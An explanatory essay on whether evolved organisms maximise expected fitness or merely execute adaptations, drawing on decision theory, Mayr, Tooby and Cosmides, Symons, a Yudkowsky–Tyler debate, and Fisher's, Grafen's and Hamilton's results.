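# Do evolved organisms maximise expected fitness, and can an unconscious instinct hold expectations?

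## What do "fitness", "expected" and "maximise" mean here?

Biologists often explain what an animal or plant does by treating it as though it were trying to leave as many descendants as it can. Researchers in evolutionary theory, decision theory and the philosophy of mind have long disputed whether organisms really do this, and much of the dispute depends on how people use a few ordinary words. The human taste for sugar is a useful example.

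Sweetness receptors on the tongue are molecular sensors that connect to the brain's reward circuitry. When sugar sets them off, the eater enjoys the taste and later wants more food like it. For most of human history, calories were scarce and ripe fruit supplied them, so people who liked sweet things were a little more likely to survive and raise children. The receptors have hardly changed since then, but a scoop of ice cream combines more sugar and fat than any food a forager could have found. Someone who eats too much of it may damage their health and perhaps their chances of having children.

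We can describe that person in two ways. The first is that the eater is maximising fitness, or at least expected fitness, because going for the calories was a good bet in the world that shaped human appetites, though it loses now that the world has changed. The second is that a mechanism that helped the eater's ancestors is still running where it no longer helps, and nobody is making a bet. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, call an organism of this second sort an adaptation-executer, an adaptation being a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Both descriptions fit someone reaching for ice cream, so we need to define the terms before asking which is right.

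### Fitness, and why biologists average it

Fitness is an organism's reproductive success, which biologists usually count in offspring. Expected fitness is the probability-weighted average of the reproductive success an organism could have in a given environment. Inclusive fitness is a wider measure that adds the effects of an organism's behaviour on its own offspring to the effects on its relatives' offspring, with the latter weighted by relatedness.

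*Much Ado About 'N'othing*, an article forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, works out an expectation for a wildebeest. The animal has a 0.3 probability of leaving no offspring, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three, so its expected number is

(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4.

In statistics, "expected" refers to a mean, so a wildebeest's expected number of calves can be 1.4, though no individual has 1.4 calves. A biologist can calculate this mean for a creature that anticipates nothing. In everyday English, an expectation is something that somebody has. Someone who explains the sugar-eater's trouble by saying that the eater's expectations are out of date is using the word in something closer to the everyday sense, and that shift needs its own argument.

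Biologists and philosophers had a separate reason for using an average. In 1864 the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and critics have asked ever since what "fittest" adds to "survival". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Differences in fitness are supposed to cause differences in reproduction, but on this definition fitness is just reproduction, counted afterwards. The explanation of why some organisms left more offspring is then that they left more offspring, which is true whatever happens and explains nothing. Philosophers call this the tautology problem.

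One way to avoid circularity is to define fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the "design problems" that its environment poses. This has some intuitive appeal (thick fur solves the problem of cold), but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can list all the problems or measure how fully a given animal solves them. Worse, the natural way to define a design problem is as something that affects how many descendants an organism leaves, which makes the definition of fitness circular again.

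Most philosophers of biology adopted a different solution, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. They treated fitness as a propensity, a disposition to produce offspring with some probability for each possible number. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it off the shelf, and an organism can likewise have excellent prospects but die in a flood before it breeds. Because an organism's prospects can differ from its actual reproductive success, claims about fitness can turn out to be false. If the shade-tolerant variant of a plant is fitter than the intolerant one, and both breed true, then the tolerant variant should increase faster, and a botanist could find that it does not.

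Defining fitness as a propensity makes it harder to measure. Suppose biologists estimate the fitnesses of two types at seven to three, but the next generation comes out at five to five. If fitness were the number of offspring produced, the types would have been equally fit. If fitness is a propensity, either the estimate was wrong or chance intervened, which biologists call drift. Censuses of earlier generations cannot settle which, because the same doubt applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists still need an independent way to judge how an organism's traits suit its surroundings. The design-problem idea, which looked hopeless as a definition of fitness, is therefore still useful as a source of evidence about it.

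Under one definition in early work on propensities, an organism is fitter than another if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. An organism can be fitter in this sense and still have the lower average. For example, an organism with a 0.6 chance of leaving three offspring and a 0.4 chance of leaving none will probably leave more than one that is certain to leave two, but its average, or expected number, is only 1.8. Philosophers still disagree over whether the plain average is the right summary when offspring numbers vary.

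In the sugar case, the important words in the definition are probably "in a specified environment", because a strong taste for sugar has a different expected fitness among foragers than in a street full of ice cream shops. Anyone who claims that people maximise expected fitness has to say which environment the probabilities come from. Overeating looks like a failure to maximise if we use today's environment, but it can look like a success if we use the ancestral one. In that case, expected fitness no longer describes the prospects of the person who is overeating today.

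### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

People who defend the maximising description often compare organisms to expected utility maximisers, a concept from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Each outcome's weight is the probability that the act will lead to it, and its utility measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility, on one fixed scale of utility.

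It is not obvious where the numbers on that scale come from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed the subject mainly in qualitative terms in the first edition, and added the derivation from axioms as an appendix to the second. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles, where a gamble is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists the four axioms, which in plain words are:

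- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with some probability, otherwise C" to "B with the same probability, otherwise C", whatever C is.

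Suppose a forager prefers honey to berries and berries to nothing. An observer can give honey a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of honey, and otherwise nothing, that the forager finds exactly as good as berries for certain. If that chance is 0.6, the observer gives berries a utility of 0.6. The forager is then offered either a 0.5 chance of berries or a 0.4 chance of honey, with nothing otherwise. Independence allows the observer to replace the berries with a 0.6 chance of honey, so the first option becomes a 0.3 chance of honey. A forager that obeys the axioms will therefore take the 0.4 chance. Multiplying utilities by probabilities gives the same answer, because the berries option has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the honey option has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

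The theorem makes this general. If an agent's preferences obey the four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

where the *x*s are the outcomes and the *p*s their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The observer did all the arithmetic here, working backwards from the forager's preferences. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, accordingly says that an agent who obeys the axioms "behaves as if" she is maximising the expected value of a utility function. On the orthodox view, he adds, the function represents her preferences and does not explain them. He retells Hansson's story of a professional gambler who may have one copy of a book for certain, or toss a fair coin for three copies or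 nothing. The gambler takes the single copy. A utility theorist calls him risk-averse because he has turned down an average of one and a half books. The gambler is indignant, because he gambles for a living and simply has no use for a second copy. The orthodox theorist considers this protest irrelevant, because "risk-averse" describes only the pattern of choice, whatever the gambler was thinking. Some reject this view, including the economist Maurice Allais, who insisted that utility was psychologically real.

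If utility is only a representation, it is easy to see why biologists would want to apply it to creatures without much of a mind. Okasha notes that when behavioural ecologists speak of choice, they require only that behaviour can vary with circumstances. A fish "chooses" between many small eggs and a few large ones, and a plant "chooses" between germinating this year and waiting for a better one. But the theorem is about preferences, and *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article on the subject, warns that the link between preferences and overt choice is far less direct than behaviourists supposed. We cannot ask a plant what it prefers, as we can a person, so its behaviour is the only evidence.

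IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was an explicit maximiser because it gave positions numerical scores and chose moves by estimating their effect on the score. An as-if maximiser is a system that behaves as a maximiser would, whatever happens inside it. A vast printed table listing Deep Blue's reply to every position would be an as-if maximiser, since it would play the same chess without scoring anything.

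The theorem gives only limited support to the claim about fitness, for two reasons. First, it doesn't restrict what the agent prefers. An animal that consistently pursued sugar, comfort or the smallest possible family could satisfy all four axioms. Showing that an animal maximises expected utility therefore doesn't show that its utility function matches fitness, which is a separate and much stronger claim. Second, an observer who is free to redefine the outcomes can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms. If an animal takes honey over berries, berries over roots, and roots over honey, it violates transitivity, unless the observer counts honey with roots on offer as a different outcome from honey with berries on offer. Redefining outcomes in this way removes most of the claim's content along with the violation, so the observer has to fix the list of outcomes beforehand.

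### Three claims in one verb

Someone who says that evolved creatures "maximise fitness" could mean any of at least three things.

People who say that organisms maximise fitness may be making any of three claims. The selection claim is that natural selection tends to increase fitness in populations over many generations, because variants that reproduce better become more common. The as-if claim is that individual organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness. The representation claim is that organisms represent their fitness internally and pursue it, much as Deep Blue pursued a good position.

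Philosophers of biology commonly distinguish talk about selection from talk about organisms. In his review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson reports that Okasha separates treating the products of selection as agents from treating the process itself as one. Okasha thinks it is well grounded to treat organisms this way, but often misleading to treat the process this way. Wilson gives the example of a cactus, whose spines biologists can usefully describe as a strategy for pursuing the goal of survival against animals that would eat it, even though the cactus has no psychology with which to reason from ends to means. He finds this way of talking everywhere in evolutionary biology.

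In most cases, one of these claims can hold without another. Selection could favour a sweet tooth for a thousand generations and leave behind people who overeat as soon as sugar is cheap. The selection claim would then hold, but the as-if claim would fail, at least in the new surroundings. The cactus might fit the as-if claim very well, though hardly anyone would say it represents its fitness. A man who deliberately tried to have as many descendants as possible, but planned it badly, would represent the goal without behaving like a maximiser.

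The three claims also require different evidence. Testing the selection claim requires records of which variants spread and why. The as-if claim requires observations of behaviour across a range of conditions, preferably including some that the organism's ancestors never met. The representation claim requires examining the mechanism. The sugar-eater's mechanism clearly registers sweetness, but whether anything in it registers descendants is a separate question.

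### Why the warbler left

Some defenders of the maximising description think their dispute with its critics comes from confusing levels of explanation. On this view, maximising expected fitness is why organisms behave as they do, and evolved mechanisms are how they do it. The zoologist Ernst Mayr drew the underlying distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), where he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of 25 August.

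Mayr gave four answers and thought them equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals (a screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays put). The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave. A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day. Mayr called the day length and the weather, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes. The winter shortage of food and the inherited disposition are the ultimate causes, which natural selection has built into the species over thousands of generations. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, and an ultimate explanation gives the reason why selection favoured that mechanism.

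Mayr thought biologists had wasted a lot of effort by treating proximate and ultimate causes as rivals. Some early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any age, even when it is far too young to leave the water. Both explanations can be right. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues ask in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* whether the distinction is still useful half a century on, and note that Mayr's account remains widely accepted.

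People reach for ice cream proximately because of their taste receptors and reward circuitry, and ultimately because ancestors with a taste for sugar left more children. So far the defenders have a point, since "it tastes good" and "liking it helped people reproduce" can both be true.

Mayr's view of purpose is harder to assign to either side. He held that natural selection has no purpose, but that a migrating bird does act purposefully, because it carries a program in its genes. He called the bird's purposiveness "purely mechanistic", the same as that of a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs. He also didn't think such programs had to be rigid. A newly hatched goose inherits a capacity to learn, and takes the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. A young cowbird inherits something closer to a finished picture, since it grows up in another species' nest and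 seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. An organism that "only" runs its evolved mechanisms may therefore also learn a fair amount.

The distinction may not end the dispute. An ultimate explanation, in Mayr's sense, is a historical account of which ancestors reproduced and why. The claim that someone alive today is maximising anything, even in the as-if sense, is about the present, so a person could accept all of the history and still doubt it. Suppose New Hampshire's winters became so mild that insects flew all year. The shortening days would presumably still send the warbler south, at least for many generations. One biologist could say that the bird was still maximising its expected fitness, but with outdated expectations. Another could say that it was doing what had worked for its ancestors. The two might agree about every fact of the bird's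 physiology and past.

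## Do organisms maximise fitness, or only carry out evolved behaviours?

The term "adaptation-executer" comes from Tooby and Cosmides's *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a chapter in which they argued that social scientists should treat the human mind as a product of evolution. They described organisms as machines for reproducing themselves and their kin, and held that natural selection is the only known source of complex functional design in undomesticated species. But they denied that organisms therefore aim at fitness.

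Tooby and Cosmides argued that selection changes which inherited designs are common over many generations, according to how those designs affect reproduction. It cannot tailor one individual's behaviour to one situation. The individual's inherited mechanisms, together with input from the environment, cause that behaviour. These mechanisms often produce behaviour that suits the situation, but not always. Some of them probably work by pursuing goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But Tooby and Cosmides thought that none of them has fitness as a mentally represented goal, and they doubted that anyone could build such a goal into any computational system.

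Tooby and Cosmides illustrated the difference with a woman salting her breakfast. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers might ask, "How is Susan increasing her fitness by salting her eggs?" Tooby and Cosmides would ask what evolved salt-preference mechanisms she has, if any, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Their question leaves open whether the salt does Susan any good and whether humans have a special mechanism for salt at all.

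Most of this is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself rule out maximising, because one of the inherited mechanisms might be a maximiser. All of Deep Blue's moves came from its program and the position on the board, but it was still maximising a score. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing in the organism represents fitness. Tooby and Cosmides mostly relied on earlier work to support that claim, including their own and that of the anthropologist Donald Symons.

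### What Symons thought was missing

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied to Paul Turke, an anthropologist who defended studying human behaviour by measuring its effects on reproduction. Symons thought this practice confused whether a trait is an adaptation with whether it currently increases reproduction. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history and design, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone today. Counting offspring can even make an adaptation look harmful. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest young, because they are the sickest.

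Symons took a human example from the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which obviously damaged their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, all for enough to smoke for twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less successful in finding wives. Symons complained that researchers like Turke, whom he called "adaptivists", respond to such data by looking for some hidden reproductive benefit. He saw no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, and was more interested in what researchers could learn from the drugs about the evolved chemistry of the brain.

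Turke had described harmful behaviour in new environments as potentially "off track". Symons replied that a hand with six fingers is off track because the typical human design has five, but that maximising fitness is not part of that design. Nor, he argued, was there a designer who wanted creatures to maximise their fitness. The goal was therefore "instantiated nowhere", so people who fail to maximise fitness are not off track.

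Symons also rejected a proposal by Robin Dunbar, who studied animal and human social behaviour. Dunbar had suggested that the different social systems within a species might all express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Using an analogy from Turke, Symons compared this to a chess program whose only rule is "win". Such a program couldn't choose a move, because the rule gives a goal but no way to reach it.

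The analogy shows that a goal alone isn't enough to produce behaviour. A goal might still be useful alongside other machinery, and a chess program can certainly contain a test for checkmate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who otherwise sides with Tooby and Cosmides, says in *Thou Art Godshatter* that evolved creatures with an explicit concept of fitness seem quite possible in principle. The claim that humans have no such goal doesn't depend on whether he is right.

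### Alexander's case for starting with behaviour

Tooby and Cosmides named Turke and the zoologist Richard Alexander as holding "somewhat contrary views". In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), Alexander held that evolutionary biology's basic postulates are wrong unless organisms are "reproductive machines", which is close to what Tooby and Cosmides said themselves. The two sides disagreed about what researchers should look at first.

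Selection affects a brain mechanism only through the behaviour it produces. Alexander concluded that evidence of design usually appears first in behaviour, and that researchers must then infer the underlying mechanisms. He argued that nobody can confidently identify a mechanism without some idea of what it is for. He could cite Cosmides and Tooby, who had written in 1987 that it is nearly impossible to work out how a psychological mechanism processes information without knowing its function. He also complained that Symons kept telling people to look for mechanisms but did not describe one.

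The complaint is a bit harsh on Symons, who did offer hypotheses. One was that people unconsciously average the faces they see into a template of attractiveness. This led him to ask what happens to the template in a modern city, where people see a much wider range of faces than their ancestors did. He would not have reached that question by counting people's children. Still, he had to start from the idea that the mechanism was for choosing mates, so Alexander's point about function stands.

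Alexander didn't think that people consciously try to reproduce. They may seek status, which may be linked to power, power to wealth, and wealth to access to what reproduction requires. They may never think about reproductive success, or may vehemently deny that it is their goal. It is unclear how far this differs from the adaptation-executer view. A person who seeks status for its own sake is pursuing a proximate goal, and will presumably keep pursuing it even if high status stops leading to more children. Alexander himself described the function of the mechanisms in historical terms, saying that they tend to maximise inclusive fitness "in the environments of history".

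Their remaining disagreement is partly factual. Alexander thought that other people were the most important part of the environment in which the human mind evolved, and that this part had changed less since the Pleistocene than many assume. If so, the old goals could still serve reproduction fairly well. According to Symons, Turke went further and proposed that consciousness evolved to cope with new social conditions. It lets people imagine social scenarios and draw on many specialised mechanisms at once, and Turke suggested that researchers could investigate how close it comes to a general fitness maximiser.

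### Yudkowsky's cookie and Tyler's chess computer

The argument reached a wider audience through Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), a blog post that takes its title from Tooby and Cosmides. Yudkowsky compares taste buds with tools. A toaster's maker intended it to make toast, but the toaster won't reshape itself to accept a whole loaf, because that intention isn't inside it. He then separates a taste bud's evolutionary cause from its structure, from its consequences today, and from the meaning of eating chocolate, which he leaves to the eater to decide. The consequences may be that the eater has more chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children.

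Yudkowsky also says that nobody who was deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is surely too strong, since sharing a cookie could help someone attract a partner, but it illustrates the difference between maximising fitness and carrying out evolved behaviours. He thinks it isn't quite right, either, to say that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society, because people don't ask themselves what would have helped their ancestors to reproduce, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate.

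A commenter addressed as Tim objected at length beneath the post. He was apparently Tim Tyler, because he linked to his own page, *Nietzscheanism*, which is on the same website as Tyler's *Lotus Artificial Life*. He argued that calling an organism an adaptation-executer is like calling Deep Blue an instruction-executer. The description is true, but it concerns how the machine works. Deep Blue plays as it does because it maximises the expected value of its position. Organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. When they fail, he wrote, it is "just that their expectations may not be a good match for reality".

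Tyler rightly objected to the argument from mechanisms that a system running on instructions can still be a maximiser, because every physical maximiser must run on something. His opponents therefore had to find a difference between Deep Blue and an animal. One suggested that Deep Blue calculates how good its position is, while animals attend to food, danger and mates without calculating anything about their fitness. The same critic cited the definition on Tyler's website of an expected utility maximiser as an agent that considers its actions, computes their consequences and rates them. The critic thought even a higher mammal would struggle to meet that definition.

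Tyler gave two answers, which support different claims. One was the behaviourist answer that an organism counts as an expected fitness maximiser if it responds to its inputs in roughly the way that such a maximiser would. This is the as-if claim, and Deep Blue's calculations are irrelevant to it because the printed table of chess moves would also qualify. The other answer was that every maximiser uses some internal stand-in for what it maximises. If animals pursue something like happiness, then happiness may be how they represent expected fitness. This is a version of the representation claim, and it needs evidence about what goes on inside the animal.

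The second answer is better than it may look. Deep Blue couldn't calculate most games through to the end, so its score was a stand-in for winning. A fair comparison would match the score with the pleasure of eating, and winning with leaving descendants. Deep Blue explicitly maximised only the stand-in, and perhaps an animal does something similar. This makes the critic's contrast between Deep Blue and an animal less sharp.

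Deep Blue's score is a stand-in for winning, and it can stop working as one. If the organisers of a tournament announced that whoever gets checkmated wins, Deep Blue would go on checkmating its opponents and losing. It seems much more natural to say that it was still raising its score, which no longer led to a win, than that it was still trying to win with mistaken expectations about the rules. The program wouldn't detect the change, and it would keep playing the same way despite its defeats until its programmers stepped in.

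People who overeat sugar seem to be in much the same position. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, a creature that valued fitness explicitly would stop eating fatty foods once it learned that they no longer helped. People who learn all about nutrition may decide not to eat ice cream, but they still find it delicious. If the only problem were a mistaken expectation, we would expect correcting it to have more effect. Tyler could reply that the outdated expectation belongs to the taste mechanism and not to the person. He said something similar about plants, whose "expectations" are mostly that the world is like the one their ancestors experienced. That reply may be defensible, but it uses "expectation" for something very different from what Deep Blue did when it searched ahead.

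### Does fitness add anything once the mechanism is known?

Tyler thought that people plainly act as though they care about their fitness. Kick a man in the testicles or threaten his son, he suggested, and observe the results. A critic answered that the kick hurts. Evolution explains why it hurts, but anyone who already knows that it does gains nothing from evolutionary theory in predicting what the man will do next. The critic's term for this was "screened off", which comes from probability theory. If pain is the whole of the proximate cause, then

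P(he doubles up | pain and its evolutionary history) = P(he doubles up | pain).

The point is correct when a complete proximate cause is available, but psychologists rarely have one. When they don't, thinking about fitness can help them guess which mechanisms exist and what triggers them, as Alexander and his opponents agreed. It can also help explain why the same man is prone to feelings as different as pain from a kick and fear for his son. Nothing in the feelings themselves explains this, but their effects on ancestral reproduction might.

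Screening off also doesn't prove that organisms don't maximise. Someone who knew the state of every transistor in Deep Blue could predict its next move without mentioning the score, but the score still affected how the machine played. If the programmers had changed the value it gave to a bishop, it would have played differently. By contrast, the taste mechanism doesn't respond to sugar's present effect on fitness. If sugar became harmless tomorrow, or twice as harmful, people would enjoy it exactly as much as they do today, unless the change somehow reached their taste buds, brains or beliefs.

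Tyler's distinction between "why" and "how" therefore still holds, and one of his opponents conceded that the two explanations aren't exclusive. But the distinction supports less than he wanted, because the "why" concerns ancestors, as with Mayr's warbler, and Tyler was describing what living organisms attempt to do.

### Could anything count against the maximiser claim?

The harshest criticism in the thread was that Tyler's theory was empty. One commenter, apparently Z. M. Davis, whom Tyler addressed in reply, wrote that a nontrivial number of people deliberately have no children, and that a theory that can explain them can explain anything. According to a later comment, "trying to maximise expected fitness" can be read in two senses. In the broad sense, it fits everything that any evolved creature does, including suicide before having children, so it hardly helps predict behaviour. In the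 narrow sense, it means that the creature explicitly tries to gain fitness, which is obviously false.

Symons had made a related charge against a different target in 1990. He took Turke's side to be arguing that human behaviour is surprisingly adaptive, and that people must therefore have a psychological mechanism surprisingly close to a general fitness maximiser. This argument shows only that behaviour is as adaptive as the mechanisms behind it make it. He pointed out that people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but no one would try to learn how vision or movement works from that correlation. Symons was objecting to the inference about the mind, and didn't deny that we could find out whether behaviour is surprisingly adaptive.

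Tyler replied that adaptive explanations were never meant to cover every case. Organisms suffer from brain damage, cancer, infections, malnutrition and "misconceptions", and these exceptions don't make the rule vacuous. He is right about some of them. A doctor can diagnose malnutrition without knowing how many children the patient has, so a biologist can exclude such cases in advance and still find that the rule is false for the rest. For the same reason, a claim about what organisms typically do can be true even if some kill themselves.

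Misconceptions are more of a problem, because if the only evidence that an animal has a false expectation is that it failed to maximise its fitness, no failure can count against the theory. Healthy people who choose to have no children are the difficult case, because many of them know what contraception does. Tyler suggested that barrier contraceptives needn't lower inclusive fitness, since they can allow a family to put its resources into fewer children, who then compete better. This could be true of some small families, and counting their later descendants would test it. But it doesn't apply to people who have no children and don't help their relatives raise any.

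Satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would not show that an organism maximises fitness either, since a creature devoted to sugar could satisfy them as well as one devoted to descendants. This holds even if, as Tyler also argued, creatures that depart from the model can waste resources for no benefit, and selection should tend to remove such weaknesses.

Someone who claims that organisms maximise fitness can keep the claim from being empty by specifying the environment and the measure of fitness before looking at the behaviour. If the specified environment is today's, chosen childlessness is evidence against the claim. A claim about an ancestral environment could also be refuted, for example if a common human appetite turned out to have been harmful there too. The claim becomes empty if its defender waits for a counterexample and then picks an environment where that behaviour would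 have increased fitness.

Tyler countered that nobody had ever thought that organisms maximise their actual fitness, and that Tooby and Cosmides had invented the idea for rhetorical purposes. Presumably nobody did think that, since actual fitness depends partly on luck. But some researchers did expect people to maximise their fitness in the world they live in. Symons quotes John and Stamati Crook, who compared the reproduction of Tibetans who did and did not marry polyandrously (with one woman having more than one husband). They called it the central Darwinian prediction that humans endeavour "consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success", and they tested it under conditions that included landlords and taxation. Data like these bear on expected fitness in present surroundings, so Tooby and Cosmides were criticising a view that some researchers held, though not Tyler's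 version, in which the expectations may be out of date.

His claim that biologists rely heavily on fitness maximisation is better supported. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch quotes textbooks on life histories and behavioural ecology that list it among their basic assumptions. In both passages where this assumption is explicit, however, natural selection does the maximising. A researcher can use this assumption to predict how animals behave without taking a view on what the animals mentally represent.

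### Where the two sides still disagree

Sorting the positions by the three claims removes a good deal of the conflict.

| | Selection claim | As-if claim | Representation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooby and Cosmides | Accept | Often true, but not a principle that governs behaviour | Reject |
| Symons | Accepts | A poor guide to how the mind works | Rejects |
| Alexander | Accepts | Accepts for historical environments, and expects much of it to hold today | Doesn't require a conscious goal |
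| Yudkowsky | Accepts | Rejects for modern surroundings | Rejects |
| Tyler | Accepts | Accepts, relative to the organism's "expectations" | Accepts at times, through a stand-in such as happiness |

Everyone accepts the selection claim, and nobody in the table thinks that people generally aim consciously at inclusive fitness, though Tyler did suspect that people's professed motives hide more selfish ones. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. The two sides have different names for a creature with outdated appetites, but the choice of name doesn't change what we should expect a person to do in front of an ice cream shop.

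Tyler's argument about stand-ins needs pleasure, or something like it, to represent fitness, but his opponents can say that pleasure merely correlated with fitness in the past. Settling this would take an account of what makes one thing represent another, which more facts about behaviour wouldn't supply.

They could also disagree about how well evolved creatures cope with change. One commenter objected that higher animals learn, and that people can resist their adaptations or improvise new behaviour, so they must be more than adaptation-executers. Tyler agreed that brains exist partly to keep an unfamiliar environment from breaking the genetic program. Tooby and Cosmides can accept all of this, because the ability to learn is itself an adaptation, and what an animal learns need not increase its fitness. A child who finds out which shop sells the best ice cream gets better at obtaining sugar,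 but whether the child leaves more descendants as a result depends on the circumstances, including the period in which the child lives.

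## Does natural selection produce organisms that behave as if they maximised something?

Tyler and his opponents all accepted that selection makes variants that reproduce better more common. This alone does not establish the as-if claim, that after enough generations organisms must end up behaving like maximisers. Biologists have tried to prove something of this kind since 1930, with some success, but only for particular quantities and under particular assumptions.

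Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, set two conditions that a quantity has to meet. The organism must control it, because an organism can't maximise something it can't affect. Selection must also favour genes that increase it.

An animal's number of offspring meets one condition but not the other. It is obviously connected with selection, since offspring carry their parents' genes, but it depends partly on how much help the animal gets from its neighbours. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, compare it with being in a group of four. An animal can have a tendency to join groups, but it can't determine by itself how many others join.

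### Fisher's theorem

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. The idea is easiest to see in a population without sex, where each type breeds true and always leaves the same number of offspring. If type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the population and leaves *w*ᵢ offspring, its share in the next generation is *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄*, where *w̄* is the average number of offspring. Working out the new average from these shares gives

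change in *w̄* = variance of *w* / *w̄*.

A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. Suppose half the population leave one offspring each and half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 0.5. In the next generation, the type that leaves three makes up three quarters of the population, so the average is (¼ × 1) + (¾ × 3) = 2.5.

Sex complicates this, because parents pass on genes and not whole genotypes. Fisher's own theorem uses only the part of the variance in fitness that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte 2020) describes a naive interpretation of the theorem, on which selection always raises a population's average fitness. But in some well-known cases the average stays the same or falls. On the later interpretation that Paternotte describes,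 average fitness would rise if the environment stayed fixed. However, the environment includes the other members of the population, whose genes are changing too.

A simple game shows how much this matters. Animals meet in pairs at random, and each would leave four offspring if it were left alone. A helper gives its partner three extra offspring and has two fewer itself. Each animal then leaves the following number of offspring:

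| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 5 | 2 |
| Non-helper | 7 | 4 |

A non-helper leaves two more offspring than a helper whatever its partner does, so non-helpers spread until no helpers are left. Selection therefore lowers average fitness, from five offspring each when all are helpers to four when none are.

Fisher's theorem still holds here in its later interpretation. If 90 per cent of the animals are helpers, the average is 4.90 offspring. One generation of selection cuts the helpers to about 86 per cent. If each type went on leaving as many offspring as before, the average would rise to 4.97, exactly as the formula predicts. But each animal now meets fewer helpers and so has about 0.11 fewer offspring, which brings the average down to 4.86.

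Selection therefore makes fitter variants more common, but it does not necessarily make the population fitter on average. This example is still consistent with the as-if claim, since each non-helper does as well as it can with the partners it meets. As Paternotte points out, a population in which every individual maximises something can still be in a collectively bad state.

### Grafen's maximising agent

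Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, tried to establish the as-if claim for individuals directly. He compared an organism to an agent facing an optimisation problem of the kind economists use. The agent has a feasible set *S*, the range of phenotypes (bodies and behaviours) it could have. Its instrument *s* is what it can vary within that range, and an objective function *φ* gives each option a score. The agent picks *s* from *S* to make *φ*(*s*) as large as possible. For a bird deciding how many eggs to lay, *S* might be the numbers from one to six, *s* the number it lays, and *φ*(*s*) the number of chicks it can expect to raise from that many eggs.

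Paternotte explains that Grafen proved links in both directions between organisms solving such a problem and a population being at equilibrium. Roughly, if every organism has the best feasible phenotype, selection won't change the population. Conversely, if selection won't change the population and no feasible alternative could spread, every organism has the best feasible phenotype. These links don't guarantee that a real population reaches equilibrium, and they don't identify *φ*, which biologists have to work out for each kind of situation. For social behaviour, Grafen argued that *φ* is inclusive fitness, but his argument assumed that the effects of different neighbours on an individual add up, and it excluded cases where a type's fitness depends on how common that type is.

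### Hamilton's rule

In the game above, helping died out because animals met at random. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 what happens when animals interact with relatives. He used a coefficient of relatedness, *r*, which measures how much more alike two animals are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings, ⅛ for cousins and 0 for strangers.

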